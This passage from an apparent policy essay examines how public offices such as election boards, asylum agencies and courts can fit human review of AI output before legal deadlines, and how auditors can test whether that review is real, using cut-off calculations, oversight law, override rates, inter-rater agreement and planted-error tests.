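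Letting the default outcome stand takes no work, so an overwhelmed office may do it by accident. This is fairly safe if the default is that an asylum claimant waits, but not if it is that a deportation flight leaves. In the Texas case, the Supreme Court held that 14 hours and 28 minutes without a ruling had the practical effect of a refusal, so the detainees could appeal. Alito replied that the judge had been working diligently and had given the government a very short deadline to respond. Even a judge who works diligently may not rule in time to protect the applicant.

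### Setting a cut-off for AI output

To leave time for a human check, an office needs an internal cut-off after which no new AI output can enter the process. It can calculate one by working backwards:

1. Find the finality date, and any earlier legal deadline for responses or notices.
2. Subtract the time people need to respond and the time needed to notify them.
3. Subtract the time for correcting mistakes found in review.
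4. Subtract the review itself, which takes V × L divided by the number of reviewers, plus a reserve.

Suppose a California county holds a local election on Tuesday 2 March 2027. The last mail ballots arrive on Tuesday 9 March, and the county plans to certify on Friday 19 March. For local elections, AB 827 requires notices at least eight days before certification and lets voters respond until 5 p.m. two days before certification.

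The last delivery contains 6,000 envelopes, and the software refers 600 to staff. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 30 hours, or six hours for each of five reviewers. The office adds three hours per reviewer in case someone is ill or the work goes slowly. Reviewers compare signatures from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m.

| Step | Latest time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Certification** | Friday 19 March | The county's chosen date |
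| **Voters' responses** | Wednesday 17 March, 5 p.m. | Two days before certification |
| **Notices in the mail** | Thursday 11 March, 5 p.m. | Eight days before certification |
| **Review ends, corrections begin** | Thursday 11 March, 3 p.m. | Two hours to fix mistakes and print notices |
| **Review begins** | Wednesday 10 March, noon | Nine working hours before 3 p.m. on Thursday |
| **Last AI output** | Wednesday 10 March, noon | Nothing new may arrive during the review |

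Reviewers have only a day and a half of the ten-day window. A manager who counted back from certification would mistakenly think they had a week to spare. The law also generally requires the office to mail each notice by the next business day after it questions a signature, so staff can't hold Wednesday's notices until the following week.

At noon on Wednesday, any envelope the software has not scored goes straight to staff. If the scanner broke that morning before the software had scored any, the reviewers would need 30 hours for the 600 difficult signatures and, at 30 seconds each, 45 hours for the other 5,400. They would need 75 hours in total and have only 45. The county could then move certification to Tuesday 23 March. The last day for notices would move to Monday 15 March, giving the five reviewers two more working days, or 60 hours. State law permits this because the county has 30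 days to certify.

In a regular statewide election, certifying later would not help, because the 14-day and 22-day limits are fixed. These limits give voters certainty but leave the county no spare time, so it would have to arrange for extra reviewers in advance.

A judge can do the same calculation in minutes. Suppose a removal flight leaves at 8 p.m. and officials need an hour to take someone off it, so the order must go out by 7 p.m. Review takes 30 minutes, corrections take 20, and confirming and posting the approved version takes 10, so the cut-off for the AI draft is 6 p.m. If the draft arrives later than that, the judge sets it aside and writes a short order of her own.

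### Harm from delay, and officials who want it

Waiting can cause harm. An asylum claimant with a good case may spend months unable to work or bring family to safety. If a law that violates people's rights takes effect on Monday, a judge who takes until Friday to check a draft leaves them unprotected for most of the week. A late election result can keep a winner out of office and leave constituents without a representative. It can also damage trust, even when officials are taking the time to be careful. KQED reports that Governor Gavin Newsom urged California's counties to hurry, largely because he feared that slow results would feed doubts about the election.

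Some officials may also want the delay. Certification is mandatory so that officials cannot veto a result they dislike, and because it is mandatory, a court was able to order Cochise County's supervisors to finish the 2022 canvass. A rule that let a board postpone certification until "AI review is complete" would give obstructive officials a lawful excuse, since they could always ask for one more check of the software.

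Deciding without the AI is the option least open to this abuse, because the date doesn't change. AB 827's shorter working days are also fairly safe, since they apply only when only voters' corrections remain, and the county must still certify on time. A presumption in favour of counting a ballot also keeps the date fixed, and it applies to every voter regardless of which candidate is ahead.

Extensions are riskier. Under AB 5, a 13-day count can be extended by public notice, and nobody can refuse the extension. This works because the final deadline stays fixed, but the same rule would be dangerous for certification itself. If certification needs more time, a court should grant it for a fixed number of days, on evidence of a specific failure such as a broken scanner. Administrative stays need a fixed end for the same reason. Officials have little opportunity to abuse the suspension of removal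 during an appeal, because the right belongs to the claimant, but claimants can use it to gain time. A faster tribunal would reduce the incentive to appeal for delay without exposing people to wrongful removal.

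## Testing whether the human review was real

Meeting the deadline doesn't show that people really checked the AI's output. To test that, an auditor needs a legal standard for the review and evidence of what the reviewers did. The law provides part of that standard but doesn't specify how long a review should take.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

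These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, which include asylum and the courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. For systems that public authorities already use by then, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly first. The Act will not cover the British and American bodies discussed here, though it could cover authorities running the EU's border procedure for asylum.

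Suppliers may also argue that a tool falls outside the rules because it only does preparatory work, such as summarising an interview. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, calls for a narrow reading of such exemptions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. With some exceptions, its Article 22 protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover decisions in which a human had even a nominal role, but European regulators have said that oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

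The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the UK's version of Article 22, and its section on automated decisions has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act lists only one factor to consider, how far the decision relies on profiling, and lets ministers define the test further. If a significant decision is solely automated, the person affected must be given information about it and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

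The Act is stricter about decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's religion or political opinions, and most asylum decisions do. Officials cannot fully automate these decisions unless the person explicitly consents or the law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. An asylum refusal could therefore be unlawful if a court found that AI had in effect made it, though this would be hard to prove if the tool only wrote summaries.

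The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Another firm, Burges Salmon, reports that reviewers must understand the system, consider the relevant data, be able to change the outcome, and review each decision before it is applied to the person. A check made after a deportation flight has left would therefore not count. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

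The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not bind the federal courts or county election offices.

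None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, or specifies what should happen if the review is unfinished at the deadline. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act requires suppliers to make people aware of automation bias, while the public body controls the workload that helps cause it. Article 26 requires the body to give overseers the "necessary support", which Laux and Ruschemeier think plausibly includes action against automation bias. A court might decide that support includes enough time, but the article contains no explicit time requirement.

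### Can people do what these rules ask?

Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. The policies generally treat a human overseer as a safeguard that makes a government algorithm acceptable.

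Oversight is a safeguard only if people can recognise bad output and correct it, and Green concludes from the research that they usually cannot. People follow wrong advice even after training and instructions to verify it. When they overrule an algorithm, they often make the result worse, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers. Green also sees a contradiction in asking staff to judge the predictions of an algorithm that their agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

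If human review doesn't work, rules that require it give false reassurance about flawed tools. They also shift the blame from the leaders who chose a tool to the employee who used it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a "horrible investigation".

Green would keep human oversight but stop treating it as sufficient. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it, by testing it first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would monitor the oversight afterwards.

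One reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions a judge cannot look up, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas an election worker can look at a signature and a clerk can look up a case. In the North Carolina trial, reviewers cleared about 97% of the signatures that the software had failed to match. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. This reply is good for flags and citations but weaker for summaries, because finding an omission requires reading the whole source.

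Oversight may also fail because reviewers work in poor conditions. Faas and colleagues describe an account by Sterz and others in which effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. An employer can provide much of this. Green agrees that better design could help and says it is an open question how much. But a binding deadline leaves reviewers tired and without time to gather the knowledge they need.

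Critics can also question whether the overrides were mistakes. Green treats it as harmful when judges detain people whose risk scores favored release, but the judges may have considered something the scores left out. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that nothing outside legal procedure can establish whether a judicial decision is correct. That would make it harder to prove either that judges overrule algorithms badly or that a court's reviewers improve on the AI.

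Research since 2022 supports a more moderate version of Green's claim. In the alien puzzles, the half of participants who overrelied less on the AI were more accurate than the AI alone, even when hurried. Some people can oversee AI under time pressure, at least on a task with clear rules. Green considered it promising to ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice, but this has since had mixed results.

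The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a report on recruitment tools in which the ICO found that most employers thought their tools only supported human decisions. In practice, these employers were making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. The legal opinion on the Home Office tools warns of a similar risk in asylum decisions.

Green is right that an agency should have to prove that people can oversee AI, although it is too strong to say that they cannot. An agency that works to deadlines should test the people overseeing its AI under deadline conditions. Even good results would not answer Green's other objection, that some tools are unjust however accurate they are and that effective oversight makes them harder to oppose.

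### What the override rate can show

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. It is cheap to collect, and it sets an upper limit on the detection rate:

detection rate ≤ override rate / AI error rate

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers overturn 2% of its outputs, they catch at most 40% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, that is 20 errors out of 50. If eight of the 20 overturned outputs are correct, the reviewers catch only 12 errors, or 24%, and introduce eight new ones.

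The office has to estimate the AI's error rate from a random sample, so the upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers caught is uncertain too. If 300 careful checks find 15 errors, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. If reviewers overrode 2% of the AI's outputs, that limit could be anywhere from 25% to 67%.

Frequent overrides do not prove that the review is good. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers overturn 2%, at least half of the outputs they overturned were correct. Some regulators' guidance nevertheless treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green replies that officials should improve or stop using an algorithm they trust only when people override it often.

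The override rate can rise while review gets worse. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of early cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Near the deadline, when lawyers write their papers in a hurry, the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch only 40% of the errors. If reviewers never change a correct output, the override rate rises from 3% to 4%, which looks like greater care, but the share of cases with an uncaught error triples from 2% to 6%.

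An AI summary contains no decision for a caseworker to override, so to test the review, an asylum office would have to record each correction caseworkers make to a summary. The office still wouldn't know about omissions the caseworkers missed.

### Minutes, opened files and second reviews

Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely proves automation bias, because psychologists need many observations to establish a bias. They suggest that experts examine the conditions of the review, including time stamps that might show a lack of attention.

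Review times are better evidence of an empty review than of a real one. Nobody can read a 50-page transcript in four minutes, but a file may stay open for an hour because the caseworker went to lunch. An average can also hide rushed reviews, since 20 minutes could mean 39 minutes on half the cases and one minute on the rest. The ICO describes this kind of uneven review in recruitment, where a manager may weigh up one candidate's score, profile and responses but reject another with a click because of a low score. An auditor should therefore count the cases that took less time than a careful reviewer needs.

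A record of which sources the reviewer opened has similar limits. A caseworker who never opened the transcript probably did not check the summary against it, unless she read a paper copy. If she opened it, she may have looked only at the first page. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, opening more pages did not lead to significantly better choices.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tested a more elaborate measure on 40 programmers, who had either one hour or four to build an application with AI tools. Software recorded their keystrokes, clicks and screens. If a person completes a task in n steps with AI and would have needed m steps without it, the offloading score is

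(m − n) / m

A programmer who took 11 steps instead of 20 would score 0.45. The average score was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not clearly differ on simpler measures. People kept 15% of the AI-written code with the short limit and 5% with the long one, but with only 20 people in each group this difference could have been chance. Ratings of mental effort were almost identical.

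The number of steps without AI is an estimate for an average person. The researchers assumed that people rely more on AI when hurried and used this assumption to test their score, so the result is weak independent evidence that the assumption is true. A high score is not always bad, since some programmers who relied heavily on the AI used it to learn and understood their code well. Still, an office that tracks only how much AI text survives, or asks staff how hard they worked, could miss a change in how they work.

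A second review gives better evidence if the second person has seen neither the AI's output nor the first person's answer. But two people can agree often without looking carefully. If each accepts 95% of envelopes at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Statisticians allow for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 93% of envelopes, kappa is only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagree, a third person has to find out why. In asylum cases, comparing the facts each reviewer noticed is more useful than comparing their decisions, because both can refuse a claim after missing the same threat.

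If reviewers record an answer before seeing the AI's, the office can also calculate the weight of advice for numerical judgments, or count how often reviewers change their answers.

### Planting errors on purpose

An office can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the work and counting how many they find. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers find 24 of 30 planted errors, their detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 92%.

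The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a good guide to how many real errors they catch only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. A wrong date is much easier to spot than a threat the AI left out, so the office should copy mistakes the AI has actually made. Reviewers may also search harder if they know about the test. Even if they don't know, frequent planted errors can keep them more alert than they would be with an AI that is rarely wrong.

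Planted errors can also do harm. Suppose an office puts 200 errors into live files, reviewers catch 60%, and staff remove the missed ones before the decisions go out. If each removal has a 1% chance of failing, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 80 missed errors remains in a final decision. In an asylum case, an error the office planted could cause someone to be sent back to persecution.

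The safest method is to use test files that cannot lead to a decision. An election office can use empty envelopes signed by volunteers and leave them out of its official totals. A court can use papers from a motion it has already decided and add a false citation to the draft. An asylum office can use closed cases with the names and other identifying details changed.

For irreversible decisions, test files are almost always better than live ones. If an office plants errors in live files anyway, someone outside the review team should keep a list of every planted error, and the system should block the decision until that person has restored the original. If a reviewer misses the error, a different reviewer should decide the case from the clean file, because the first has read the case with a false fact in it. All of this has to finish before the office's internal cut-off.

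### Comparing early and late cases

An auditor can test whether a deadline weakened the review by comparing cases decided early with those decided in, say, the last five working days. The auditor should choose both periods before seeing the results and, if possible, compare cases handled by the same reviewers. The early period should end before the rush begins, because results from the alien puzzles suggest that people may keep hurrying after the pressure ends.

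The difficulty is that harder cases often arrive or finish late. Suppose an independent review identifies 100 AI errors in each period, and the office's reviewers had caught the following numbers:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors in simple cases** | 72 of 80 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| **Errors in hard cases** | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| **All errors** | 82 of 100 (82%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

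The measured detection rate fell by 26 points overall, but by only ten points among simple cases and ten among hard ones. If the late period had had the same mix of simple and hard cases as the early one, reviewers would have caught 80% of the 80 errors in simple cases and 40% of the 20 in hard cases, or 72 of 100. The other 16 points come from the larger share of hard cases in the late period.

The auditor has to define a hard case by something known before the review, such as the length of the transcript, the use of an interpreter or the software's score. Review time is unsuitable because a hurried reviewer spends little time even on hard cases. Some difficulties will not appear in the data, so even the ten-point fall might not be entirely due to the deadline.

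An office can deal with this better by randomly choosing when reviewers handle cases that arrived early, leaving some until the last week only if it can still review them properly. Test files avoid the risk of delaying real cases. The office can prepare equally difficult files and randomly assign half to the last week and half to an earlier period. A fall in detection is then more likely to reflect the reviewers' working conditions than differences between the cases.

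An office needs about 80 test files in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%. Reviewing 80 signatures takes four hours at three minutes each, but reviewing 80 asylum transcripts takes 96 hours at 72 minutes each, during the weeks when caseworkers have the least time. An asylum office could instead use a few test files before each deadline and combine the results over a year.

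### Records to keep before the deadline

Some evidence disappears unless the office saves it during the work, as the original restraining order in Mississippi nearly did. An office should keep:

- **The AI's output exactly as the reviewer saw it**, with the time and the version of the model and its settings, because the supplier may later change or retire the model.
- **The source file as it stood at that moment**, since later documents can make an early decision look careless.
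- **The reviewer's own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's output**, because people cannot reliably reconstruct these afterwards.
- **The times at which the reviewer opened each source and made the decision**, along with any corrections and the reasons for them.
- **The number of cases waiting and reviewers working each day**, and when each case arrived.
- **A list of cases that nobody reviewed**, with what happened to each when the deadline passed.
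- **The list of test files and planted errors**, with proof that staff removed each one before any decision became final.
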